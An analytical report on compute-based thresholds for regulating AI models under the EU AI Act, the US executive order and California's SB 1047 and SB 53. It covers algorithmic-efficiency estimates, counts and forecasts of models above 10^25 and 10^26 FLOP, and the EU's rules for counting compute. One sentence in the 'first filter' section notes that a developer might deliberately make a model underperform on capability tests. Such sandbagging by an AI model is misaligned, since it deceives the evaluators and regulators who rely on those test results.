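Wiener defended the threshold that summer in a letter to Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that opposed the bill. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* quotes his argument that the threshold excludes many models that, on current evidence, "lack the ability to cause critical harm." He wrote that developers had tested the models then available for highly hazardous capabilities, and that the bill would not cover those models. The white paper contained the same exemption, which Wiener could now support with test results.

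The test results weren't enough to support Wiener's argument, because they covered only models that existed in 2024. The exemption would also have covered every later model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however much better its algorithms were. Anderljung and colleagues had identified this weakness a year earlier. Wiener's argument works only if someone revises the threshold as evidence comes in, and he did treat it as temporary. Under the bill, a state agency could have set a different compute threshold from 2027.

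The agency could not have changed the $100 million test, which the bill adjusted only for inflation. The test was meant to exempt smaller developers, and it roughly matched the price of 10^26 operations at the time. In March 2024, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculated that price in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). Assuming low-precision arithmetic and 40% utilisation, he found that 10^26 operations would take about 34.7 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or $69 million at $2 an hour. He added 50% for bugs and failed runs, which brought the total to $104 million.

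Cheaper computing would have raised the effective threshold further above 10^26 each year without any decision by the legislature or the agency. On Clark's assumptions, a developer whose training went smoothly could have passed 10^26 for $69 million and stayed exempt until about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of an operation had then halved, the exemption would have reached 2.9 × 10^26. Anderljung and colleagues had instead wanted a threshold that falls as algorithms improve.

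The bill set a lower threshold for fine-tuned versions of covered models, 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million, probably to divide responsibility. Someone who adapted a large model would have become the developer of a new one only by adding nearly a third of the original threshold's compute. At first, the cost condition would have excluded almost no one who met the compute condition, because 3 × 10^25 operations cost between $21 million and $31 million at Clark's prices.

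### Objections and the veto

Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, criticized the California threshold on two grounds. He asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model trained with 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would not have banned such a model, so the objection depends on how much the bill's safety duties would have delayed or discouraged it. He also complained that the rule assumed only a handful of big companies would make the most capable models. That assumption reasonably described who could spend $100 million on one training run in 2024, but it was bound to become less accurate as prices fell.

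Others thought the threshold would miss too much. Sara Hooker, who led the research division of the AI company Cohere, argued in July 2024 that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as a proxy for risk. According to ABC News, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, thought the metric had been chosen in good faith but was already becoming obsolete because developers were getting more out of smaller models. He also wanted stricter standards for products with a large effect on society, whatever their size. A compute threshold can't identify those products because training compute doesn't measure how many people use them.

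Anthony Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigned for the bill, agreed that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted. But he called compute the best measure available and thought its flaws were a poor reason to do nothing.

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system would be used in high-risk settings or handle sensitive data. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building extremely powerful technology without any binding restrictions from American policymakers, and rejected any implication that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

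Newsom's point about small models is a serious objection to exempting them, but it is a weaker reason for a veto, because it supports adding rules below 10^26 and gives no reason to leave larger models unregulated. It also conflicts with the objections from investors, who wanted fewer models covered. Newsom does not seem to have considered the threshold unusable, since he signed SB 53 with the same one a year later.

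### Different targets in Europe and America

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), drawing on work by Heim and Koessler, places a threshold of 10^26 FLOP above the frontier and one of 10^25 at the frontier. The 10^26 threshold covers models with new capabilities that are hard to predict, while the 10^25 threshold covers models that may already be dangerous. A threshold of 10^24 would be the most cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily. These placements match where the frontier was in late 2023.

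The contrast is more surprising given the duties attached to each threshold. The order mostly required companies to share information, which is a light burden, so the administration could have covered many models. Europe required testing and risk reduction, yet set its threshold ten times lower. The difference makes sense if Europe wanted to cover the leading models of the day, while the White House could already read published safety reports on released models and wanted advance notice of the next ones. Only the European aim is supported by an official public statement. The evidence for the American aim is the unnamed official's remark and the pattern of the order's figures, and the link to the published safety reports is inferred from the sequence of events.

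Clark expected the lower threshold to cause trouble sooner, and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it had anticipated when it drafted the law. He wrote that few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run by March 2024, but many had spent more than $10 million, roughly what it cost to reach 10^25. He guessed that Mistral had too.

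The American threshold had a different weakness. It was set above every existing model, but once developers released models beyond 10^26, it would cover existing models just as the European one did in 2023. In September 2024, when Newsom was considering SB 1047, ABC News reported that no publicly available model had reached 10^26, though some companies had probably begun building one. The Commerce Secretary would have had to raise the threshold repeatedly to keep it covering only the next generation of models. California might instead have had to lower it to keep exempting only models that tests had shown to be harmless, as Wiener intended.

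## What theory predicted for a fixed line

Researchers predicted early on that a fixed compute threshold would need raising for one purpose and lowering for another. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explained why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, published in November 2023, between the executive order and the deal on the AI Act. In mid-2024, Hooker (2024) argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the thresholds were likely to fail. Heim and Koessler (2024) defended them in *Training Compute Thresholds* as a first filter that regulators would have to keep updating. Both sides accepted that the link between compute and capability changes over time, but they disagreed about whether compute is still worth using as a measure.

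### Two effects of rising efficiency

Pilz and colleagues start from what a developer gets for its money. Money buys operations, and operations produce performance, so they write performance p as a function of the investment i:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h converts dollars into operations and improves as hardware gets cheaper, while f_a converts operations into performance and improves as algorithms get better. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set, with 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

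Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of such gains. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment produces a better model. The paper illustrates both with three developers, who have large, medium and small budgets, and an imaginary "Capability X" that none of them can reach at first. The developer with the large budget reaches it after one round of improvements, the medium one after a second, and the small one, an individual, after a third. By then the developer with the large budget has other capabilities that nobody else has.

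Together, the two effects explain how frontier models can stay above a fixed threshold while the capabilities of earlier frontier models become achievable below it. The biggest spenders keep increasing their compute even as algorithms improve, so their newest models stay above the line. A regulator who looked only at those models would conclude that the threshold was working, even if it no longer covered the capabilities that had prompted it.

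Cheaper hardware doesn't change how many operations a capability requires, so it can't bring that capability below the threshold, but it multiplies the savings from better algorithms. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, on optimistic assumptions about chip rental, and cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace the same computation would cost about $2.6 million three years later. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled every year, matching a model trained with 10^25 operations would then take a twenty-seventh as many, which is below the threshold, and cost just under $100,000.

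The leaders' advantage can also shrink. Pilz and colleagues point out that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters. Near a ceiling the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller developers catch up. If a hazardous skill has such a ceiling, a model well behind the frontier may be as dangerous as the leader. A leading developer can also give others its capabilities at once by releasing an open-weight model. Secrecy helps preserve the lead, since leading companies now publish few of their methods and others have to rediscover them. Pilz and colleagues concluded that overseeing the biggest spenders would help with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

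### How fast a capability slips below the line

If algorithmic efficiency improves by the same factor g every year, the decline follows a simple formula:

compute needed after t years = initial compute / g^t

With g = 3, three years divide the original compute by 27. With g = 6, they divide it by 216.

| Yearly gain (g) | 10^25 FLOP becomes, after three years | 10^26 FLOP becomes, after three years | Time for a 10^26 capability to need only 10^25 |
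|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 years |

At the slower rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when European negotiators chose their threshold would take little more than GPT-3's compute by the end of 2026. At the faster rate, it would take about a seventh of GPT-3's compute. At either rate, a capability that first required 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, would by then require well under 10^25.

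The formula also suggests that the European threshold had little margin from the start. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. With g = 3, the compute needed to match it would have fallen below 10^25 FLOP about eight months later, in spring 2023, and to about 5 × 10^24 by the time of the December deal. So if the negotiators picked 10^25 to cover GPT-4, a developer with the best methods of the day could perhaps already have matched it with less compute than the threshold. This calculation relies on an uncertain compute estimate and an average rate, and it assumes that other developers had access to the best methods, which they may not have had.

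### Estimates of the yearly gain

The most cited estimate of algorithmic progress comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on three standard text datasets, the older Penn Treebank and two drawn from Wikipedia. The scores measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text. They then fitted an equation relating a model's error to its number of parameters and amount of training data, and allowed both to count for more in later years. A 2022 model might thus perform like a 2018 model with several times as many parameters and as much data. The growth in these "effective" parameters and data gives the rate of algorithmic progress.

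By this method, the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That makes g about 2.8, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. A g of 3 is therefore close to the central estimate, and a g of 6 is slightly above the range.

Ho and colleagues deliberately left out what developers do to a model after pretraining, such as fine-tuning it or prompting it to reason step by step. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then perform like an unenhanced one trained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler argued that a regulator should judge the enhanced system when choosing a threshold, and perhaps leave a tenfold safety margin for later improvements. They did not expect enhancements to let small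 models overtake much larger ones, because developers can apply the same techniques to the large models, and some techniques work better on those. OpenAI has since shifted effort to the phases after pretraining, which makes that expectation less reliable, at least for comparisons between leading models.

Other researchers think the estimate is too high. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a critique by Whitfill, who argues that the total gain, put at 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023, may be about ten times too large. Whitfill's reason is that newer models also tended to be bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute. Dividing the total by ten lowers the yearly gain from about 2.5-fold to about 2-fold. Even at that rate, after three years a developer would need only 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP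 to match a model that originally took 10^25.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range that extends much higher, from 3 to 60 times a year. It cites Ho and colleagues along with newer work by Ho and by Scher, but gives no margins of error and does not say which work the top figure comes from. A rate of 60 cannot have held generally for long. In three years it would reduce 10^25 FLOP to 4.6 × 10^19, which a single A100 chip running at full speed can perform in less than two days. Nobody has come close to reproducing the leading models of 2023 on one chip in that time. A figure that high may describe a particular test or a short period. For projections over several years, rates between 2 and 6 seem easier to defend, though nobody has shown that progress since 2023 has stayed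 in that range.

### Hazardous skills and small training runs

None of these rates measures how quickly the compute needed for a dangerous skill falls. Ho and colleagues measured text prediction, which improves fairly smoothly with compute, but not every skill does. According to Hooker, programming ability has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have been far more erratic. Halving the compute needed to predict Wikipedia articles therefore doesn't necessarily halve the compute needed to help someone grow a virus.

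The general rate could overstate or understate how quickly small models acquire a particular hazardous skill. Hooker describes how small models learn common patterns easily, while larger ones gain most on the rare material in their training data. If a skill depends on obscure laboratory knowledge, small models might acquire it more slowly than the general rate suggests. But a developer can also supply rare knowledge by connecting the model to a search tool or giving it long documents to read, and neither adds much to training compute. Specialised models may also need very little compute. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and took about 10^20 FLOP to train, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's total. They still thought that most dangerous capabilities would appear first in large general-purpose models.

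The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern language model, replaced its improved components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same error. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Including others from the published literature brought the total reduction to less than a factor of 100, or at most a factor of about 1.5 a year. Ho and colleagues found a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

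Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help large runs more than small ones. The biggest was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers, the design behind current language models. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues get a factor of about 77. The switch to transformers and a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data together account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Their largest model had only 29 million parameters, so their estimates for leading models rely on a long extrapolation.

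If they are right, a constant g overstates the decline, and the overstatement grows over time, because each year's saving applies to a smaller run than the year before and smaller runs gain less. The correction may be modest near the thresholds, since a run of 10^23 FLOP is still far larger than these experiments, some of which used only about 10^16. It matters more for the fear that anyone with a few chips will soon reproduce a leading model. The two big changes they identify date from before 2023, and newer methods may scale differently.

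### The case against the thresholds

Hooker's strongest argument combines this drift with researchers' inability to forecast how much compute produces a dangerous ability. A lawmaker would have to know this at least roughly to justify a number. The "scaling laws" that relate compute to performance reliably predict only a model's error at continuing text, and many are based on fewer than 100 models. Choosing a threshold means extrapolating well beyond existing models, to abilities the laws have not been shown to predict. She concludes that a threshold set too high becomes "decorative".

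Her evidence for the drift is less decisive. On a public leaderboard for open-weight models, the best score by a model with at most 13 billion parameters roughly doubled in two years, from 38.59% to 77.15%. She also lists small models that easily beat much larger ones, as Meta's Llama-3 8B did Falcon 180B. But these comparisons count parameters, and training compute also depends on the number of tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of text may use more compute than its size suggests. The larger models in these comparisons also tend to be older. The examples show the access effect, but leave open whether a small new model can match a large new one. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* counters that the leading language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute.

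Hooker adds that some harms, such as toxic output and the leaking of private data, grow with model size even far below either threshold. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is the wrong trigger for these harms. They would address privacy and copyright through duties on all general-purpose models, and discrimination partly through rules on how people use them, as the AI Act does. The thresholds are meant for large-scale harms, which they consider highly unlikely from models far below the frontier.

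She also warns that developers will exploit a badly specified measure. For example, a developer could avoid the executive order's stricter biological threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of its training data. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. Heim and Koessler reply that a developer who cuts compute without changing the algorithm ends up with a weaker and probably safer model. Their reply answers the claim that thresholds are easy to evade this way, but it doesn't cover a developer who finds a better algorithm, whether or not the aim was evasion.

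### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Compute correlates with a model's error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Like Pistillo and colleagues, they value compute because a developer can estimate it before training, and they add that outsiders can check it without seeing a company's secrets. Capability tests come later, and a developer might deliberately make its model underperform on them. So the law should use compute to decide which models to examine, and use the results to decide what the developer must do.

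This defence answers over-inclusion well, because testing can show that a model above the threshold is harmless and the regulator can then exempt it. Under-inclusion is harder to correct, because nobody is obliged to examine the models below the threshold. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating such models individually, whereas the American order only let the Commerce Secretary rewrite the conditions. The defence therefore depends on setting the threshold low enough that models below it are unlikely to cause large-scale harm, and Hooker thinks nobody can judge that with confidence.

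Her own remedy is a threshold that moves automatically. Regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index of several measures, of which compute might be one. This would keep the workload predictable and ensure that some models always receive scrutiny. But the cutoff would rise as the leading models improved, so models at the level of yesterday's frontier would escape scrutiny even sooner than under a fixed number. Developers would also struggle to know before training where their models would rank. The formula that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a year earlier would instead have lowered the threshold as algorithms improved.

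Heim and Koessler doubt that any automatic rule would be enough, because there are good reasons to move a threshold either way. Their reasons to raise it include the burden on smaller developers, evidence that the models it catches are harmless, and better defences in society. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicts that any fixed threshold will catch more models every year, which adds to the case for raising it. For a regulator concerned with a fixed level of risk, Heim and Koessler think the threshold should fall no faster than algorithms improve. That limit holds only if the rest of the world gets no more dangerous. If attackers become more numerous or defences weaken, a given capability poses more risk, and the threshold might have to fall faster. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a change was due.

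## How many models have crossed each line

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it was the only model above the European threshold. By mid-2025 researchers had identified 33 models above it, from twelve developers. The first model believed to have passed the American threshold, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the executive order. There has been much less public evidence since then, because the companies with the largest training runs disclose very little about them and the methods outsiders used to estimate training compute work badly on the newest models.

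### The count above 10^25

Epoch AI has made the most careful count. Its staff reviewed recent releases from seven companies known to have enough chips, and searched public leaderboards for any other model that scored as well as the weakest model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP. They did not count variants built on the same large model separately. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, gives earlier totals, mostly from Epoch AI's data.

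| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 with a published estimate |
| September 2026 | No comparable count | At least 3, one of them speculative |

Judging by the mid-2025 list, the four models from 2023 above 10^25 FLOP were GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The Future Society counted only two in December 2023, but Google announced Gemini on 6 December, the day the final trilogue on the EU AI Act began.

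The number then rose by twenty in one year. One of the new models was Mistral Large, which Epoch AI estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on its reported training cost and a cloud company's prices. Mistral released it in February 2024, before the AI Act became law and less than three months after negotiators chose the 10^25 threshold. If they chose it partly to spare Mistral, it did so only until that release.

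OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models. The rest come from nine other developers, including Huawei, ByteDance and the Saudi oil company Aramco, so the Commission's "handful" of companies was out of date by mid-2025. Of the 25 models with a numerical compute estimate, 19 took less than a tenth of Grok 3's compute. A model trained with far less compute than the leader can still be close to it in capability, so this gap alone doesn't show that the threshold covers too many models. The 19 include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which became Anthropic's flagship a week after Grok 3 came out.

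### Why some reports say 12 and others more than 30

In 2026 the website Tech Jack Solutions reported that Epoch AI's data showed 12 models above the European threshold on 20 April and more than 30 in May. It described the difference as more than 18 new models in roughly 12 days. That is very unlikely, because Epoch AI had already found about 30 a year earlier, and its *Data on AI Models* gave "over 30" in September 2025. The two counts are almost certainly based on different inclusion rules.

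Epoch AI grades its estimates by precision, and the count depends heavily on which grades a reader accepts:

| Inclusion rule, applied to the mid-2025 list | Models |
|---|---|
| High-precision estimates only | 9 |
| High-precision and low-precision estimates | 23 |
| All models judged to be above 10^25, including speculative cases | 33 |
| The same, plus models judged to be below but not safely ruled out | 55 |

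The figure of more than 30 uses the third rule. The 12 probably comes from something close to the first, since three more well-documented models after mid-2025 would raise the count from 9 to 12. A copy of the database on DataHub has separate fields for models "estimated" to be over 10^25 and models that "may" be, so two people filtering the same data can easily get different counts. The 12 could also be a count of companies instead of models, because the 33 models come from 12 developers.

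"More than 30" is the better count of models above the line, but it dates from mid-2025. The list of 33 includes no newer models, so the real total by late 2026 must be higher.

Epoch AI estimated many of the list's low-precision compute figures, including those for GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, from test scores. It inferred that these models took a lot of compute because they performed well, so their entries can't serve as evidence that models above the threshold are more capable.

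### The first models above 10^26

According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok 3 was the first model in its dataset above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Its training compute is estimated at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, bases this estimate on the training time on xAI's cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and on the company's statement that Grok 2 took more compute than GPT-4 and Grok 3 took around 15 times as much as Grok 2. Even if Grok 2 had only equalled GPT-4, Grok 3 would come to about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. A company competing for attention may exaggerate the size of its training runs, but the estimate would have to be more than four times too high for Grok 3 to fall below the threshold.

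No model released while the executive order was in force is known to have crossed 10^26 FLOP, but Grok 3 very probably crossed it in training during that time. Epoch AI takes 100 days as the typical length of the largest training runs, citing Grok 3 and GPT-4. At a steady pace, a 100-day run of Grok 3's size would pass 10^26 after about 22 days. Even if xAI had trained Grok 3 until the end of February 2025, the run would have crossed the threshold in mid-December, more than a month before the order was revoked. The order covered training in progress, so xAI probably had to report the run.

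The next few cases are less clear. Kumar and Manning mention two models above 10^26 in April 2025. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list also has two with estimates that high, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic did not release Opus 4 until May. Kumar and Manning's second model must therefore have been a different one, which later received a lower estimate or none. Opus 4 could be on either side of 10^26. Epoch AI lists it at 1.5 × 10^26 but considers anything from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 plausible, mainly because it is larger than Anthropic's earlier models.

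Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, only about 9% more than the estimate for Grok 3. In September 2026 Epoch AI still described Grok 4's training run as the largest known. That is surprising, because Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows roughly fivefold a year. If Grok 4 was on that trend, the largest run a year later should have taken about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

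Either growth slowed or developers have not disclosed larger runs, and there is some reason to suspect the second. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated in 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10^27 FLOP. He based this on Anthropic's total compute, which limits how much the company could have used on one model but doesn't show how much it did use. The essay found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. There is little better public evidence than Greenblatt's guess for the closed models of 2026.

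This is partly because estimating training compute from test scores has become unreliable. Epoch AI did not estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way because newer models reach a given score with less compute, so a curve fitted to older models would overestimate it. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use extra compute while answering and so score better than their training alone would suggest. At least one of these problems applies to most flagship models since 2025. Outsiders now mostly assume that a company with enough chips for a very large training run has done one.

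### Flagships that may be below 10^26

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same month as Grok 3. Willison (2025) reproduces a note by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, saying Anthropic told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI, relying on similar comments about cost, estimates 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. At Clark's prices from a year earlier, 10^26 operations cost $69 million, so $30 million would buy 4.3 × 10^25, which is close to Epoch AI's estimate.

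Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP and almost certainly above the European threshold of 10^25. According to Epoch AI's figures, Grok 3 took more than 13 times as much compute to train. A rule set at 10^26 would have covered Grok 3 but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though both were flagship models released in February 2025.

Whether OpenAI has crossed 10^26 FLOP is harder to establish. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5, also released in February 2025, at 6.4 × 10^25, but this is a low-precision figure. Estimates from test scores are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an underestimate of that size would put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26. On the same list, Epoch AI groups it with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, which also suggests that the true figure may be higher.

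GPT-5, which followed in August, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, companies had reportedly stopped seeing enough benefit from ever larger pretraining runs, and many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Epoch AI attributes GPT-5's lower compute to OpenAI's shift towards the phases after pretraining, which take little extra compute to expand while they are small. If reinforcement learning makes up 5% of a training run and pretraining the rest, making reinforcement learning ten times larger increases the total by 45%, whereas making pretraining ten times larger increases it more than ninefold.

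If the listed figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 was below the American threshold, but if GPT-4.5 took 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, GPT-5 could be on either side. GPT-5 was probably above the European threshold either way, because every full-sized OpenAI language model with an estimate on the list took at least 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

California's legislature passed SB 53, which uses the 10^26 threshold, in September 2025, a month after GPT-5's release. By then, a leading company's new flagship model could plausibly be exempt for reasons unrelated to how dangerous it was.

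### The forecast for 2028

In April 2025 Kumar and Manning forecast how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They started from the total compute available for AI and worked down to individual models.

They expected total AI compute to grow by a factor of about 4.1 a year. This is a weighted average of two estimates, 6.3 from past training runs and 3.4 from an analysis of chip supply, with three times as much weight on the second. They assumed that developers would use 40% of the total to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of all training compute. Finally, they filled each size band with randomly chosen models until its share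 of compute ran out, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

The most important uncertain input is the largest model's share of the year's training compute. Gemini Ultra used 37% of the total in 2023. A share that large leaves little compute for other models of the same size, but if the largest model used only 5%, there could be twenty of that size. Kumar and Manning let the share vary between 5% and 50%.

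| End of year | Above 10^25: median (90% interval) | Above 10^26: median (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

For the European threshold, the forecast was on track when the detailed count stopped. Epoch AI's total rose from 24 at the end of 2024 to 33 in mid-2025. Another nine in the second half of the year would have brought it to 42, close to the forecast's median of 45. For the American threshold, only three models have published estimates (Grok 3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4), which puts the count at the bottom of the forecast's interval for the end of 2025. The interval for 2026 starts at 12, far above the public count. But the forecast covers all models that exist, while public estimates cover only those that outsiders can measure, so the shortfall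 is weak evidence that the forecast is wrong.

Kumar and Manning consider their forecast well supported because its intervals contain every observed count from 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because they built the model with data from those years. Their 2024 result is better evidence because they left that year's data out of the fitting, although they did supply the size of the year's largest model. They predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI found 24. They also warn that their medians are probably too low, because their data contain only "notable" models, such as those that are expensive, heavily used or highly cited. This hardly matters near the frontier, but it affects the 10^25 count more each year as the frontier moves further above that threshold.

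A month later, Epoch AI published its own projection, with faster growth in the number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP: about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and over 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median for the start of 2028 was only 47. Even in Epoch AI's pessimistic scenario, in which investment levels off after the computing clusters already under construction, 61 models exceed the threshold by 2030. Both forecasts use the same database, so their agreement that numbers will rise steeply is not fully independent.

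Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the frontier. A rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend. A regulator could plan its staffing around that, but it would need to know the size of the largest run, which outsiders no longer know. The Commission may be better placed to know this, because it asks developers who notify it to state their compute to two significant figures.

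### What counts as training compute in Europe

The number of models with legal duties differs from the number above 10^25 on Epoch AI's list. Kumar and Manning note that the AI Act does not cover models offered only outside the EU, which may exclude some of the four Chinese models among the 33. They were also unsure whether video generators such as Sora would count as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) largely settled that question by including text-to-video models in their working criterion, unless a particular model is too narrow to count as general-purpose.

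The Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run as one model. If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o, the three entries on Epoch AI's list could legally count as one model. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

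As a general rule, the European Commission expects developers to count all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. Its guidelines are not binding, but it will base enforcement on them.

| Included | Excluded |
|---|---|
| All computation that directly updates the model's parameters | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
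| Training other models whose weights the developer merges in or starts from | Training a parent model for distillation, in which a new model learns from an existing one |
| | Training reward models, exploratory research and failed experiments |

A developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. The guidelines do not mention reinforcement learning by name, but the compute used to update the model's parameters clearly counts. The compute used to generate the practice answers very probably counts too, because the answers contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data. Training a separate reward model to score the answers is exempt.

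These choices can decide whether a model near the threshold is classified as above or below it. By the usual rule, pretraining an imaginary model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below 10^25. If 2 trillion of those tokens were synthetic, and the developer had kept only one in five of the tokens generated by another model of the same size, that model would have generated 10 trillion tokens. Generating text takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, so this would add 2 × 10^24 FLOP and bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold. If the synthetic data were publicly accessible, the total would stay at 9 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply.

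Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. If the developer uses no private synthetic data but adds 1.5 trillion tokens of reinforcement learning, the parameter updates bring the total to 9.9 × 10^24. Counting the compute used to generate the practice answers raises it to 1.02 × 10^25. Whether to count that compute is the one point the guidelines leave to interpretation, and it would decide whether the developer has to notify the Commission.

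The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer honestly believes to be accurate within 30%. A developer could therefore report 9.9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was almost 1.3 × 10^25. Six of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list have estimates between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^25, so their classification could depend on whose estimate the Commission accepts. Epoch AI's figures may also be lower than the legal totals, because Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute separately.

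The exemption for distillation has the largest effect. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 FLOP training a large model with 200 billion active parameters, then has it generate 10 trillion tokens to train a small model with 20 billion. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the data takes 4 × 10^24, so the total that counts under the Commission's rules is 5.2 × 10^24, about half the threshold. Including the large model's own training would make the total more than ten times higher. The exemption is practical, because without it every small model distilled from a large one would be above the threshold, however weak it was. But Google warned in 2023 that a developer could train a small model to imitate a large one, and under the rules such a model can gain much of the large model's ability while none of the large model's training compute counts toward its total.

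## What models below the lines could do on general tests

By December 2024, a model trained with a third of the European threshold's compute was outperforming GPT-4, the model that threshold was probably meant to cover. Since then, models below 10^25 FLOP have stayed within months of the frontier on many general tests, though they lag further behind in advanced science. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, because their developers tend to publish the parameter and token counts needed to calculate training compute.

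### Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3

Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, was well above the European line. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training budget as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts pretraining at 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used almost twelve times as much compute.

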